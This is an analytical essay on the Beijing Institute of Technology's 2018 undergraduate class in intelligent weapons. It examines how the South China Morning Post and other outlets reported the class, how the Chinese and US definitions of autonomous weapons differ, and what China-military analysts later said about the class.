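# How Western media and analysts received the Beijing Institute of Technology's AI weapons class of 2018

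## The class that opened in October 2018

In October 2018 the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT), a Chinese university with a long history of weapons research, opened a four-year undergraduate class in weapons that use artificial intelligence. Thirty-one students joined it straight from secondary school. The class drew attention abroad on 8 November, when the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, published Stephen Chen's *China's brightest children are being recruited to develop AI 'killer bots'*. Governments had already spent part of that year arguing at the United Nations over whether to ban weapons that pick their own targets, and BIT was now teaching 18-year-olds to build something that sounded very similar. How similar it was depends on what the class taught and what the Chinese term "intelligent weapon" covers.

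### The university

According to Beijing Institute of Technology's *普通高等学校本科专业设置申请表* (2019), an application to the education authorities for a new degree subject, the university began in 1940 as the Academy of Natural Sciences in Yan'an, the Communist Party's wartime base in north-west China, and was the first science and engineering university the party founded. It later became Beijing Industrial College before taking its present name. It answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose remit includes the defence industry, rather than to the Ministry of Education. It is also a big general technical university, with 70 undergraduate degree subjects, 2,017 full-time teachers and 3,686 new undergraduates in the year before the application.

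Weapons have been part of BIT's work since its founding. China Daily's *Weapon Science and Technology* (2023), a profile of the discipline at BIT, traces it to the Yan'an academy's departments of mechanical and chemical engineering and describes it as the earliest specialty in China to support equipment for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The field now ranges from explosives to systems for destroying targets. By 2020 BIT had seven undergraduate degrees in weapons across four schools, according to *多学科交叉融合的兵器类工程人才培养模式探索与实践* (2020), BIT's report on how it was changing those degrees. One of the four is the School of Mechatronical Engineering, which combines mechanical engineering with electronics and control. It grew out of a department that opened in 1954, and China Daily's *School of Mechatronical Engineering* (2023) reports that it has 219 full-time teachers and a strong focus on the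 military industry.

These are mostly BIT's descriptions of itself, so the superlatives should be read with caution. The same applies to Beijing Institute of Technology's *高等教育教学成果奖鉴定意见* (2022), an appraisal of BIT's teaching reforms for a national teaching prize. The office of Beijing's recommendation committee for the prize organised the appraisal, but BIT presided over it. The seven appraisers came from other universities, the PLA and the arms industry, and they praised nearly everything. But they also noted the concrete fact that BIT had led the drafting of the national teaching standards for weapons degrees. That role puts BIT near the centre of its field, and Chen likewise ranked it among China's top weapons research institutes. The class of 2018 was therefore a new course at an old weapons school, rather than a sign of a civilian university turning to arms.

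### The policy of 2017

Chinese government policy partly explains the timing of the class. In July 2017 the government issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called for more use of AI in military command, wargaming and defence equipment. That autumn Xi Jinping, China's leader, urged the country in his address to the Communist Party's 19th congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", meaning the spread of AI through the armed forces. Elsa Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, treats Xi's words as authoritative guidance. She adds that the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had still not published its own strategy setting out the priorities.

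So BIT had a clear political signal but no detailed instructions, at least in public. Its 2019 application cites the AI plan as a reason for training more people in unmanned systems, and lists AI, data science and intelligent manufacturing as degree subjects BIT added in 2018. A university that wanted to show it was following national policy had good reason to put "intelligent" in the name of a new class. Chen's article does not say whether anyone above BIT asked for the class.

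### Selection

Chen gave the class's official name in English as the "experimental programme for intelligent weapons systems". He reported, citing BIT's website, that the university had chosen 27 boys and four girls, all aged 18 or under, from more than 5,000 candidates.

The evidence for what the university was looking for is weaker. It comes from a BIT professor who had taken part in the screening and spoke to Chen on condition of anonymity because the subject was sensitive. The professor said that intelligence was not enough and that the selectors also wanted creative thinking, a willingness to fight and persistence. Patriotism and a passion for developing new weapons were required, according to the professor. This account may well be accurate, but it is one insider's description and not a published admissions rule.

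Chen does not explain who counted as one of the 5,000 candidates. They could have been applicants to the class, applicants to BIT through a wider admissions round, or pupils whose records the recruiters looked through. If all 5,000 applied to the class, BIT took about one in 160, which would make the class extremely selective. If they were a general pool, the ratio is weak evidence of how many teenagers wanted to design weapons. They cannot all have been BIT's own first-year students, because its annual intake was 3,686.

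Kania gives the number of students as 31 but does not mention the figure of 5,000. She cites Chen's article and an item from a Chinese security news site, whose headline has the same split of 27 male and four female students. That item appeared on 9 November, a day after Chen's article, so it may have drawn on his report and cannot count as independent confirmation.

### Teaching

The details of the four-year plan come largely from the programme's brochure, which Chen summarised in an article that also circulated as *China is recruiting its brightest high schoolers to build AI bots*. Each student was to have two senior weapons scientists as mentors, one from academia and one from the defence industry. After a short programme of coursework in the first semester, students would choose a speciality, such as mechanical engineering, electronics or overall weapon design, and BIT would place them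 in a defence laboratory in that field to learn by doing. The university expected them to go on to a PhD after the four years and, in time, to lead China's work on AI weapons. Chen cites the brochure for the mentoring arrangement and the institute for the career expectations, but gives no separate source for the steps in between.

The early move into a laboratory is the most distinctive part of the programme. Under the timetable that BIT drew up in 2019 for its new degree in intelligent unmanned systems, students take mathematics, English, programming, chemistry and military training in the first semester and do not start their research placement until the fifth. In the article, Chen does not explain how the 31 students were to fit their laboratory work around the general courses required of Chinese undergraduates.

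The three specialities Chen names, mechanical engineering, electronics and weapon design, are conventional subjects for a weapons school, and none of them is machine learning. He introduces them as examples, so the full list may have been longer, but he names no AI course, no laboratory and no weapon that the students would work on. Readers can only infer from the title how much AI the class contained.

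### The launch

BIT launched the class on 28 October at the Beijing headquarters of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker that Kania lists among the world's ten largest. The venue fits the brochure's promise of mentors from industry. It also fits military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military institutions. BIT named this policy as part of its mission in its 2019 application.

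Cui Liyuan, a student who represented the class, said in an official statement, "We are walking a new path, doing things that nobody has done before." Qi Yishen, from the eastern province of Shandong, gave a longer account, which BIT put on its website. He had liked guns and weapons since childhood and read books and magazines about them. He had a chance of a place at Tsinghua University, one of the best in China, but his visits to Tsinghua and BIT fell on the same day. He waited at the railway station in Beijing for a long time before choosing BIT. His father, who wanted him to work in the defence industry, had also influenced him.

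A university chose both statements for its own publicity, so they are poor evidence of what the other 29 students thought. Qi's story does show that BIT was interviewing for the class while he was still deciding where to study, so in his case, at least, selection came before enrolment.

### What was ordinary about it

Chinese pupils usually leave secondary school at about 18, so a first-year class at any Chinese university is normally "aged 18 and under", apart from some older students who have repeated a year. BIT had not taken anybody out of school early. It already taught weapons engineering to students of that age in its existing undergraduate degrees.

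At Chinese universities, the word "experimental" also has an ordinary meaning that refers to the teaching. An experimental class (实验班) is a small, selective group of undergraduates with its own curriculum, often one that cuts across departments. Hangzhou Dianzi University's *2020 级机械工程学院新工科创新实验班培养方案*, for instance, sets out such a class for civilian manufacturing, combining mechanical engineering, electronics, computing and management. BIT has also used small classes with outside partners in other fields. China Daily's *BIT PUMC Medical Class opens on Sept 13* (2023) describes about 40 students whom BIT teaches jointly with a Beijing medical college.

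The weapons class probably appears in BIT's own documents under names that don't mention weapons. The 2019 application mentions an "intelligent unmanned systems experimental class" that the School of Mechatronical Engineering set up in 2018, with its own curriculum and selected students. The 2020 report describes an "intelligent electromechanical systems experimental class", meant to train people for national defence and military-civil fusion. The dates, subject and small scale fit, but neither document mentions the 31 students or the launch at Norinco, so the match is likely but unconfirmed.

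### "Intelligent weapon" and "lethal autonomous weapon"

The class's title refers to intelligent weapons. In Chinese, the term covers weapons that use AI for tasks such as steering and recognising or following a target, whether or not a person gives the order to fire. Foreign readers could easily take it to mean only machines that decide by themselves whom to kill.

The PLA's official dictionary has had an entry for "AI weapon" since 2011. Kania translates the definition as "a weapon that utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". The typical components listed are systems for collecting and managing information, knowledge bases, decision aids and systems for carrying out the mission. The word "automatically" suggests that the weapon completes an attack unaided, but the inclusion of decision aids implies that a person still makes the decision. The entry does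 not specify whether or when a human must approve the attack.

Kania found that Chinese military writers tend to use the terms "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons", which is more prominent in Chinese writing on the global debate about such weapons. She thinks the difference is subtle but potentially important, because the Chinese terms emphasize how intelligently the weapon chooses and engages targets. She gives the example of a senior Chinese missile designer who said in 2016 that future cruise missiles would have a high level of AI, and that commanders would be able to control them in real time or use a fire-and-forget mode. The missile would be "intelligent" in either mode, but the commander's choice would determine how much a human controls it.

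A lethal autonomous weapon, by contrast, is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks human targets without further human action. Campaigners call it a "killer robot". This is close to the definition of an autonomous weapon in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of 2012, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A simple machine might therefore qualify, while a very sophisticated one that waits for human approval before striking would not.

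China's diplomats draw the line somewhere else again. In a paper for the UN talks in April 2018, six months before the class opened, they listed five features of the weapons they had in mind:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human being intervenes at any stage of its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it goes on learning in the field, in ways that exceed human expectations.

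Kania calls this definition perplexing yet revealing, since no armed force appears to want a weapon that it cannot turn off. Read strictly, it excludes most of what militaries, including the PLA, are developing. For example, a drone might search an area, identify a vehicle and attack it while an operator watches and can call it off. That drone is autonomous under the American directive but not under the Chinese paper. Chinese weapons engineers would call it an intelligent weapon, a term they also use for a missile that only uses AI to hold its course.

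## The South China Morning Post report and the experts it quoted

In his article, Chen gives the class's official title but doesn't explain what counts as an intelligent weapon or whether a person would still give the order to fire. The headline instead uses the words "killer bots", and much of what makes the story alarming comes from the headline and the material around it.

### Headline, picture and opening

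The phrase "killer bots" is in quotation marks in the headline, but none of the people Chen quotes use it. Chen doesn't use it in the body of the article either, where he writes about "AI weapons". Editors commonly write newspaper headlines, so the choice may not have been his.

"Children" is a loaded word too. In the body of the article, Chen mostly calls the recruits "students", though the anonymous professor calls them "kids". Some may still have been 17, so the word isn't exactly false. But in a headline with "recruited" and "killer", it suggests child soldiers more readily than first-year engineering undergraduates. Chen's opening sentence has a similar effect, because he calls them the world's youngest AI weapons scientists when they had only just started university.

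The newspaper opened the article with a still from *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute fictional film from 2017 in which swarms of cheap drones use facial recognition to hunt people down. The caption identifies it as an arms-control advocacy video. The film's only connection with BIT is a remark by one of Chen's experts late in the article. A photograph of the actual class, credited to BIT, appears further down.

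In his fourth paragraph, Chen writes that China is competing with the United States and others "in the race to develop deadly AI applications". He gives two examples, nuclear submarines with self-learning chips and microscopic robots that can crawl into blood vessels, and cites nobody for either. Kania cites an earlier article of Chen's, from July 2018, as a source on a classified Chinese programme on AI submarines. She considered fully autonomous submarines a long-term objective and thought AI that helps detect targets and supports decisions was more feasible in the meantime. A submarine with that kind of AI still has a human commander. Chen does not explain who is building the microscopic robots or what would make them deadly, and he links neither example to the class.

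Without this framing, the article is a report on a small, selective weapons course. Chen names no autonomous weapon that the students would build. He comes closest when he paraphrases one expert as saying that the students would design AI to "weaponise self-learning, intelligent and automated systems". That description could include many weapons that act only on a human order. Weapons that select whom to kill without human input appear in the article only in other people's reactions and in a Chinese government paper on the subject.

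### Eleonore Pauwels

The expert was Eleonore Pauwels, whom Chen quotes at much greater length than anyone else. She was a research fellow on emerging cybertechnologies at the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research in New York. She held that post in 2018 and 2019, according to the Global Center's short biography, *Eleonore Pauwels*. Before that she had spent ten years at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a Washington think tank, and had also been an official at the European Commission.

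She studied what happens when AI is combined with other technologies, especially biology. *How to Optimize Human Biology* (Johnson and Pauwels, 2017) considered the ethical and legal questions that could follow if doctors used AI and genome editing together. Two months after Chen's article, the United Nations University published Pauwels's longer report on AI and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* (2019). *Bio Plus X* (2019), an arms-control study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, drew on one of her briefing papers. She was well qualified to talk about AI and biology, but none of these works was about how China trains its weapons engineers.

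Pauwels had already written about a race between the US and China over AI and genetic data in medicine. The subtitle of *Who Will Own The Secrets In Our Genes* (Pauwels and Vidyarthi, 2017) includes the phrase "A U.S. – China Race". She again described China's plans to become a leading power in the field in an interview for *The Great US-China Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence Race* (Kuo, 2017). But in Chen's article, it is Chen who uses the word "race" and states that AI offers China "a new security arsenal". Pauwels comes closest to this when she comments that AI combined with other technologies would have "drastic implications for security and military dominance".

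### Was it the first in the world?

Pauwels told Chen that no university had previously run a course meant to "aggressively and strategically encourage the next generation" to develop and use AI for military purposes. Chen does not report any comparison with other courses that would support this, and the claim is hard to test because it is unclear how aggressive an earlier programme would have to be to count.

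Taken broadly, the claim is doubtful. Military academies in many countries take students at 18 and teach them engineering for war, and BIT had long offered undergraduate degrees in weapons. Chinese universities had also worked on AI for weapons before 2018. Kania describes a laboratory at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology that researches automatic target recognition, which is software that finds and identifies targets in sensor data. In 2016 a team at a state-owned missile maker held a contest in which companies and universities applied AI to recognising targets on radar. Kania does not report whether undergraduates took part in either.

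BIT may at least have been the first university outside the armed forces to open an undergraduate class with AI weapons in its name. The class would then be new in its name, its openness and perhaps how early its students specialised, but training young people to apply computing to weapons was not new.

Her next point was a contrast with the United States. It had similar programmes, she said, such as those of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for new technology, but they operated in relative secrecy and employed only the best established scientists. BIT seemed more focused on training students to turn AI into weapons, and it was this "concept" that she called "extremely powerful and troubling". (In the summary under the headline, the newspaper applied those words to the course.)

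The comparison is uneven. DARPA funds research and does not run undergraduate degrees, so one would expect it to work with established scientists. Some of its work is also public, such as the driverless-vehicle competitions it held in the 2000s, which university teams with students on them entered. It would be fairer to compare BIT with American universities and military academies that train future defence engineers, but Chen's article does not do so. It's also odd to criticise BIT for its openness, since Pauwels could comment on the class only because the university had advertised it.

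### Toxins, genes and surveillance

She then said the students could use their knowledge to combine AI with biotechnology, quantum computing, nanotechnology and robotics. She asked readers to imagine swarms of robots that put toxins into food supplies. She also suggested that students might start thinking about how to combine AI with genetics to make weapons that could target "specific populations" with "surgical precision". New forms of warfare could follow, she said, such as highly automated cyberattacks, or a network of robots and sensors that would attack, defend and gather intelligence.

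It is unclear how much Pauwels knew about the curriculum. BIT had launched the class only eleven days before the article appeared, and Chen does not say whether she had read the brochure or was responding to his description of it. The specialities he names do not include biology. Her wording is suitably cautious ("you could envision", "may also lead"), but in an article about 31 specific teenagers, the possibilities she describes can easily read as a forecast of what those teenagers would make.

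The genetic weapon is the most frightening of her examples and the least connected to the class. It would have to recognise genetic traits that are common in one population and rare outside it. Experts regard such weapons as a distant prospect at best, according to Stanford Law School's *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies*, which finds that American security concerns about genetic data are mainly economic. Biberman, in *US-China Rivalry in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, is more worried and thinks the military uses of biotechnology may range from precision targeting to mass destruction. This disagreement about where the technology is heading does not depend on a mechatronics class in Beijing. The network of robots and sensors, which many armed forces want, is more closely connected to the class because it needs the mechanical and electronic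 engineers that BIT was planning to train.

Finally, Pauwels argued that because China's AI strategy is based on military-civil fusion, somebody could misuse a military prototype for surveillance or harm in civilian life. This concern is better supported than the one about toxins, given BIT's close ties to the arms industry. It is also plausible because software that recognises a vehicle or a face for a drone can do the same for a police camera. But the argument applies to Chinese military AI in general. The class would add to the danger only by adding engineers, and first-year students had no prototypes for anyone to misuse.

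### The case for worrying about the students

Her concern about the students themselves is harder to dismiss. She does not explain it in the article, but her reasoning might be that people learn what is normal in a profession from those who train them. With the mentors, early laboratory placements and PhDs that BIT had planned, a student could get from school to the top of a weapons programme without ever working closely with anyone outside it. A scientist who took up defence work at 40 would at least have seen how other people use the same technology and had time to decide what not to build.

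Chen describes the course only briefly and mentions no teaching on ethics or the laws of war, though there may have been some. In a working paper for the UN talks, China (2022) later wrote that people who develop autonomous weapons must receive "comprehensive and systematic training" and observe ethics and the law.

The argument is weaker because it applies to every weapons degree, although it probably matters more for AI, where engineers have fewer settled rules. It is also weaker because BIT was choosing people, such as Qi Yishen, who already wanted to do this work. The class might still have shaped which weapons they thought acceptable, but nobody could have known in November 2018 whether it would.

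### Russell's objection

Stuart Russell, who directed the Centre for Intelligent Systems at the University of California, Berkeley, called the programme "a very bad idea". He told Chen that machines should never decide to kill humans, because weapons that do so quickly become weapons of mass destruction and make war more likely. He hoped that the students would start their course by watching *Slaughterbots*.

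The film shows what Russell meant by mass destruction. A rifle needs a soldier to fire it, and a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot. If drones can find their own victims, a few people can release thousands of them, and the number of dead no longer depends on how many people are willing to kill. Chen mentions that campaigners showed the film at a UN arms-control meeting in Geneva in 2017, but not that Russell helped make it and speaks at the end.

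Russell and Pauwels were therefore objecting to different things. Russell objected to weapons that choose and attack people by themselves, and would object just as strongly if experienced scientists in their fifties built the drones in the film. His stated objection would not apply if BIT's graduates built only weapons that wait for a person's approval, though Pauwels could still worry about teenagers learning to weaponise AI. Russell's argument counts against the class only to the extent that its students go on to make weapons that attack without that approval. They might, but Chen offers no evidence that BIT planned it.

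### Beijing's answer and its definition

Chen also asked China's foreign ministry about the class. The ministry replied that China was developing AI to serve its economy, society and science. It added that it was aware of the possible problems with lethal autonomous weapons and encouraged other countries to explore ways of preventing them. Chen reports no comment from the ministry on the class itself.

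Chen then turned to the position paper that China had submitted to the UN talks that April. In the passages he quoted, Beijing warned that these weapons would lower the cost of war to the countries using them and so make wars more frequent, which is close to Russell's argument. Beijing also opposed any conclusion that might "impede the development of AI technology" until there had been further discussion. Chen left out the paper's list of the weapons' five features, which included being impossible to stop and learning beyond human expectations. Without it, a reader could suppose that Beijing meant the same weapons that an American officer or a campaigner would call autonomous.

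The omission matters because of a criticism published seven months earlier. *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) argued that banning only weapons with those features could be a symbolic step that implicitly legitimizes other highly autonomous weapons. China's delegation announced on 13 April that it wanted a ban, but told the meeting that it meant a ban on use only, so countries could go on developing and building the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

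China's position had also shifted. In a December 2016 paper it had supported a binding protocol, modelled on the existing one against blinding lasers. The April 2018 paper did not repeat this, but the delegation called for a ban a few days later. Kania suspected that China was being deliberately ambiguous, which would let it put pressure on the United States while keeping its own options open. In 2020 she allowed that the foreign ministry may instead have had no agreed position, since the military sometimes sidelined it on these questions. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) lend this some support in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, which traces China's ambivalence to competing practices in its economy, science, defence and diplomacy.

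*China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed some Chinese delegates and found that they did not see the definition as narrow, because they expected weapons without any human oversight to become real soon, especially in the United States. That expectation may be sincere, and it would explain why they thought such a ban worth having, but it does not answer Kania's point about everything the ban would leave out. China's 2022 paper kept the five features and proposed banning weapons that have all of them, while each country would decide how to regulate the rest. Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) found the same threshold still in China's contributions to the talks through 2025.

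Although Kania distrusted Beijing's diplomacy, she thought it unlikely, in the same 2018 article, that the PLA would send fully autonomous killer robots into battle, partly because the technology was too brittle and partly because of the PLA's command culture. Its leaders insist on central control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom of action, so she expected them to care a great deal about keeping control of their machines. Chen's article included the warnings from Pauwels and Russell but not this view from Kania, who studied the Chinese military.

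The UN talks have still not produced a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that countries agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

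## How other outlets retold the story

Other outlets picked up Chen's article on the day it appeared, and some reprinted it. In Malaysia, The Star ran Chen's text under the same headline. The American site Business Insider appears to have reprinted it too, under the milder headline *China is recruiting its brightest high schoolers to build AI bots* and with photographs of Chinese soldiers, paramilitary police and Xi Jinping. These reprints kept the SCMP's facts, but the facts began to change when journalists rewrote the article.

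Business Insider also ran its own version, *China is said to be recruiting an elite group of 'patriotic' kids*. Two British technology sites followed, The Register with *Chinese teen braniacs are being trained to build new AI weapons* and Computing with *China recruits "patriotic" teenagers to work on AI weapons*. The American technology site Futurism ran a short item, and NextShark, a site for Asian-American readers, published Samson's *China Recruits Their Brightest Children to Help Develop ‘Killer Robots’* (2018). All five credit the SCMP. None quotes anyone on the class whom Chen had not already quoted, or mentions contacting BIT, so they seem to have done no original reporting on it.

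| Version | Students | Age | What they would develop | Outside experts on the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 31 | "aged 18 and under" | "AI weapons" ("killer bots" in the headline) | Pauwels and Russell |
| Business Insider | 31 | "under 18" | "AI weapons" | None |
| The Register | 31 | "under 18" | "new AI weapons" | None |
| Computing | 27 | "18 or younger" | "autonomous armaments" | None |
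| Futurism | 31 | "under the age of 18" | Weapons that decide when to kill | None |
| Samson | No total | "aged 18 and below" | Weapons using AI ("Killer Robots" in the headline) | Russell |

### Ages and numbers

Changing "18 and under" to "under 18" turns a first-year class that might include a few 17-year-olds into a class made up entirely of minors, which is unlikely given the usual school-leaving age in China. The three outlets in the table made this mistake, as did Fudzilla's *Chinese kids building AI weapons* (2018). Computing and NextShark got the age right, as did The Jakarta Post's *China to train its brightest students to develop AI weapons* (2018).

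The word "children" in Chen's headline may have encouraged the error. Business Insider went further, calling the students "kids" in its own voice and illustrating the article with a 2015 photograph, taken at a barracks in Hong Kong, of a PLA soldier guiding a child who was pretending to fire a handgun. The picture has nothing to do with BIT, and it probably did more than the wrong age to make readers think of child soldiers.

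Computing's figure of 27 is the number of boys, so it seems to have left out the four girls when condensing Chen's sentence. Fudzilla reported "more than 27 boys and four girls", apparently moving "more than" from the 5,000 candidates to the students. These careless mistakes hardly affect what a reader would think of the class.

A more important change concerned the 5,000 "candidates", a term Chen used without explaining how BIT had counted them. Business Insider and The Jakarta Post called them "applicants", and Futurism wrote that more than 5,000 students had reportedly applied. That may be right, but Chen had left open whether the candidates had applied, and the new wording gives the impression that thousands of Chinese teenagers were competing to design weapons. iNews America's *China recruits teenagers to build AI weapons* (2018), a post on an anonymous blog, went further and described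 all 5,000 as under 18 and "patriots".

The same blog wrongly credits Pauwels's remark about the first such university programme in the world to an interview with Business Insider. The wording is what she told Chen. The blogger may have found Chen's article on Business Insider's site, which would explain the mistake, but a reader of the blog would think that two news organisations had interviewed her separately.

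### From "intelligent" to "autonomous"

Futurism made the most serious change to the story. It said the programme aimed to develop intelligent weapons systems, which it defined as "weapons that can decide for themselves when to take a human life". Chen had not defined the term, which in Chinese usage also covers weapons that require a human order. Futurism therefore presented a weapons engineering class as one in lethal autonomous weapons, without citing any evidence about the curriculum.

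Chen and his editors are partly to blame. After a headline about "killer bots", a still from *Slaughterbots* and Russell's warning against machines that decide to kill, readers could reasonably conclude that the students would build such machines. Futurism then stated this as fact. It also contrasted China with the 26 UN members that had endorsed a ban on such weapons, without mentioning that China had called in April for a ban on their use. That call was narrow and possibly tactical, but omitting it made the contrast look much sharper than it was.

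Computing used the less explicit phrase "autonomous armaments", which could mean several things, though it wrote in its subheading that the teenagers would "research and build lethal weapon systems". NextShark changed "killer bots" to "killer robots" but kept the quotation marks. In the body of the article, Samson wrote only of weapons that use AI.

Business Insider, The Register, Computing, Fudzilla and The Jakarta Post all wrote "AI weapons" in their headlines, which is more accurate than the SCMP's original "killer bots". Fudzilla's headline, however, described the students as already "building" the weapons, eleven days after the launch. A reader who saw only the headlines might have been better informed by the retellings than by the original, but the worst errors were in the text below the headlines.

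### What the rewrites left out and put in

All five rewritten versions in the table dropped Pauwels. They left out her remarks about genetic weapons and her doubtful claim that the programme was a world first, but also her better argument, about what happens when people learn to weaponise AI at the very start of their careers. Only Samson kept Russell, but he used just the remark about *Slaughterbots* and left out Russell's reason for objecting.

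The five versions also left out almost everything about the individual students. None mentions Qi Yishen or his long wait at the railway station, and only NextShark includes Cui Liyuan, as an unnamed "student representative". All except The Register kept the anonymous professor's quotation about a "willingness to fight" and the need for patriots. As a result, the harshest description of the students reached more readers than anything the students had said, though nobody could check its source.

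To fill the space, the outlets added background on China and AI:

- The Register went through the three stages of China's national AI plan, which aims for world leadership by 2030, and reported that BIT received money from the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense. China had dissolved that commission in 2008, so this probably came from an old profile of the university.
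- Futurism added that BIT answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is correct and useful.
- Samson described a joint laboratory for military command technology, set up by Baidu, a Chinese internet company, and a state-owned electronics group. It is a good example of military-civil fusion, but he gives no link between it and the class.
- Computing argued that an authoritarian government can direct money and scientists wherever it likes, and so innovate at a pace unthinkable in a freer country. Whatever the merits of that argument, a class of 31 undergraduates is poor evidence for it, since almost any large university could afford one.

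Computing was also the only one of the five to report the foreign ministry's statement that it was aware of the problems with lethal autonomous weapons. Business Insider mentioned China's proposal at the UN, but described it as a protocol to restrict "AI weapons", a term far broader than China's own definition.

### Business Insider's quotation from Kania

Business Insider cited not Pauwels and Russell but Elsa Kania, then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the summary at the top of the article, the outlet wrote that "experts say" China's army will probably use AI in "intelligent and autonomous unmanned systems". This sentence comes straight after a description of the 31 students, so it reads like a comment on them.

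The words come from Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report on the PLA and AI that appeared eleven months before BIT opened the class, and they were not about the class. Business Insider quoted her accurately and correctly applied her words to the army as a whole, but it credited them to "experts" when she was the only one, and named her only later in the article.

Business Insider also cut Kania's sentence short, keeping only the first item in her list, unmanned systems, which was the closest to a killer robot. She went on to name the processing and analysis of intelligence, wargaming and training, information warfare, and support for commanders making decisions. Much of that is software for staff officers and would still leave the shooting to a person.

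Business Insider's introduction to the quotation also seems to echo Kania. She had written that the military side of China's rise in AI was "relatively opaque", but that Chinese-language sources still revealed early trends in the PLA's thinking and actions. Business Insider wrote that China "has largely kept" its AI weapons technology opaque, which makes the secrecy sound deliberate and leaves out how much Kania had been able to find.

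None of the five versions mentions another part of Kania's report that would have suited the story better. She listed "serious shortcomings in human capital" among the things that might slow China down, citing LinkedIn figures from early 2017 that showed 850,000 AI positions filled in the United States and 50,000 in China. LinkedIn may well miss many Chinese workers, so the true gap was probably smaller. Even so, a shortage of skilled people is a straightforward reason for a Chinese university to start training them early.

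### The 2025 criticism of the SCMP

Years later, the China newsletter Pekingnology criticised the SCMP's science reporting in general. *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post* examined nine stories from 2024 and 2025 and accused the newspaper of taking a single paper from a Chinese journal, presenting early research as a finished capability, often failing to ask independent experts, and tying the result to China's rivalry with the United States. The article named no reporters because it blamed the newspaper's editorial standards.

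Its main example is a story from March 2025 about a Chinese undersea cable cutter that, according to the headline, "could reset the world order". The SCMP reported that the device could cut communication and power cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres and that China had "officially disclosed" it. The source was an engineering paper in the journal *Mechanical Engineer*. Pekingnology found that the engineers had tested the cutter in a shallow tank, where it cut an armoured cable 60 millimetres thick. The journal charges its authors and promises them a decision within five working days, which leaves little time for serious peer review. The SCMP mentioned that the engineers had designed the tool for salvage and seabed mining, but it also imagined China using it near the American base on Guam.

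According to Pekingnology, the story later misled Bloomberg, CNN, the German think tank MERICS and the Lowy Institute in Australia. A scholar at Lowy took the "very public unveiling" as a sign that China was trying to send a message. But the paper had been in a subscription database for a month before the SCMP brought it to the general public.

Pekingnology's central criticism is convincing, because a tank test clearly falls far short of a new world order. But Pekingnology also makes mistakes. It mocks the size of the device's "fuel tank", but the cutter is electric, and the Chinese phrase refers to the oil that fills its casing. A test in a tank also doesn't show that the design would fail in deep water.

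The SCMP had already corrected two stories of this kind. In January 2024 it reported a physical link between a PLA laboratory's AI system and Baidu's chatbot, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. The newspaper then clarified that the laboratory had only tested its system on Baidu's model. Later that year it rewrote the headline and opening of a story that had credited a submarine communication test to Huawei's technology. It explained that the technology was widely used and did not belong to Huawei alone.

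Most of these complaints do not apply to the 2018 article. Chen was reporting on a class that BIT had opened, not inflating a journal paper, and he drew on several sources, including two outside experts. Stories from 2024 and 2025 also can't show how carefully the newspaper worked in 2018. Two of the complaints do apply. The headline was stronger than the reporting, and Chen tied a university course to an arms race without citing any sources.

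Pekingnology also objects that the SCMP treats whatever Chinese researchers do as the work of the Chinese government. This objection fits the 2018 retellings better than Chen's article, whose headline does not specify who was recruiting the children. Business Insider, Computing, NextShark and The Jakarta Post all made "China" the subject of their headlines, and Futurism opened with what "China believes". None of these outlets had evidence that the idea for the class came from anyone above the university, though attributing it to the government was not absurd, since BIT is a state university and was following national policy.

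## What China-military analysts made of the class, 2019 to 2026

Business Insider's 2018 story on the 31 students quoted a sentence about the PLA from Elsa Kania. Kania wrote about the class herself in April 2020, in a footnote to her paper on Chinese AI weapons. She expressed no alarm and did not say whether the class was anything new. BIT's own documents on how it trains weapons engineers suggest that, before the class opened, the university had already settled most of the arrangements Chen described.

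### Kania's footnote

Kania mentions the class in a footnote to a sentence about who is developing unmanned and autonomous weapons in China. Besides the state-owned arms groups, she sees "a growing number of new contenders", from companies such as Yunzhou Tech, which makes unmanned boats, to leading universities, including BIT. She writes in the note that BIT has established an "intelligent weapons experimental class" of 31 highly talented students, who will pursue degrees and research mentored by senior weapons scientists.

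She leaves out Chen's references to killer bots, patriotism and the students' ages. She also writes "class", which is closer to the Chinese term than Chen's "programme". She calls the 31 students an "initial class", so she seems to have expected more intakes.

The class is weak evidence for Kania's point, because undergraduates who have just started on mathematics and programming are not developing weapons. BIT was not much of a newcomer either. Its 2016 graduate programme already listed target recognition, weapon guidance and intelligent munitions among its research directions, and the university had taken doctoral students in weapons science since 1984. BIT's 2019 application for its new degree in intelligent unmanned systems is better evidence. Li Jie, one of the professors due to teach the degree, designs such systems and reported 46 million yuan of research funding over the previous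 three years.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kania listed shortfalls in the technical workforce and in engineering experience among the obstacles to China's military modernisation, much as she had in 2017. She found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that met its own definition of an AI weapon. She also noted that nobody can tell how autonomous a drone is just by looking at it.

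Kania worried mainly that the Chinese military, hurrying to catch up with the United States, might deploy weapons that were unsafe, untested or unreliable in combat. Better engineers could reduce this concern, unlike the objections of Pauwels and Russell. If BIT taught its students to test their systems properly, the class might make Chinese weapons both more capable and less prone to accidents, though Kania does not draw this conclusion herself.

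### Her two sources

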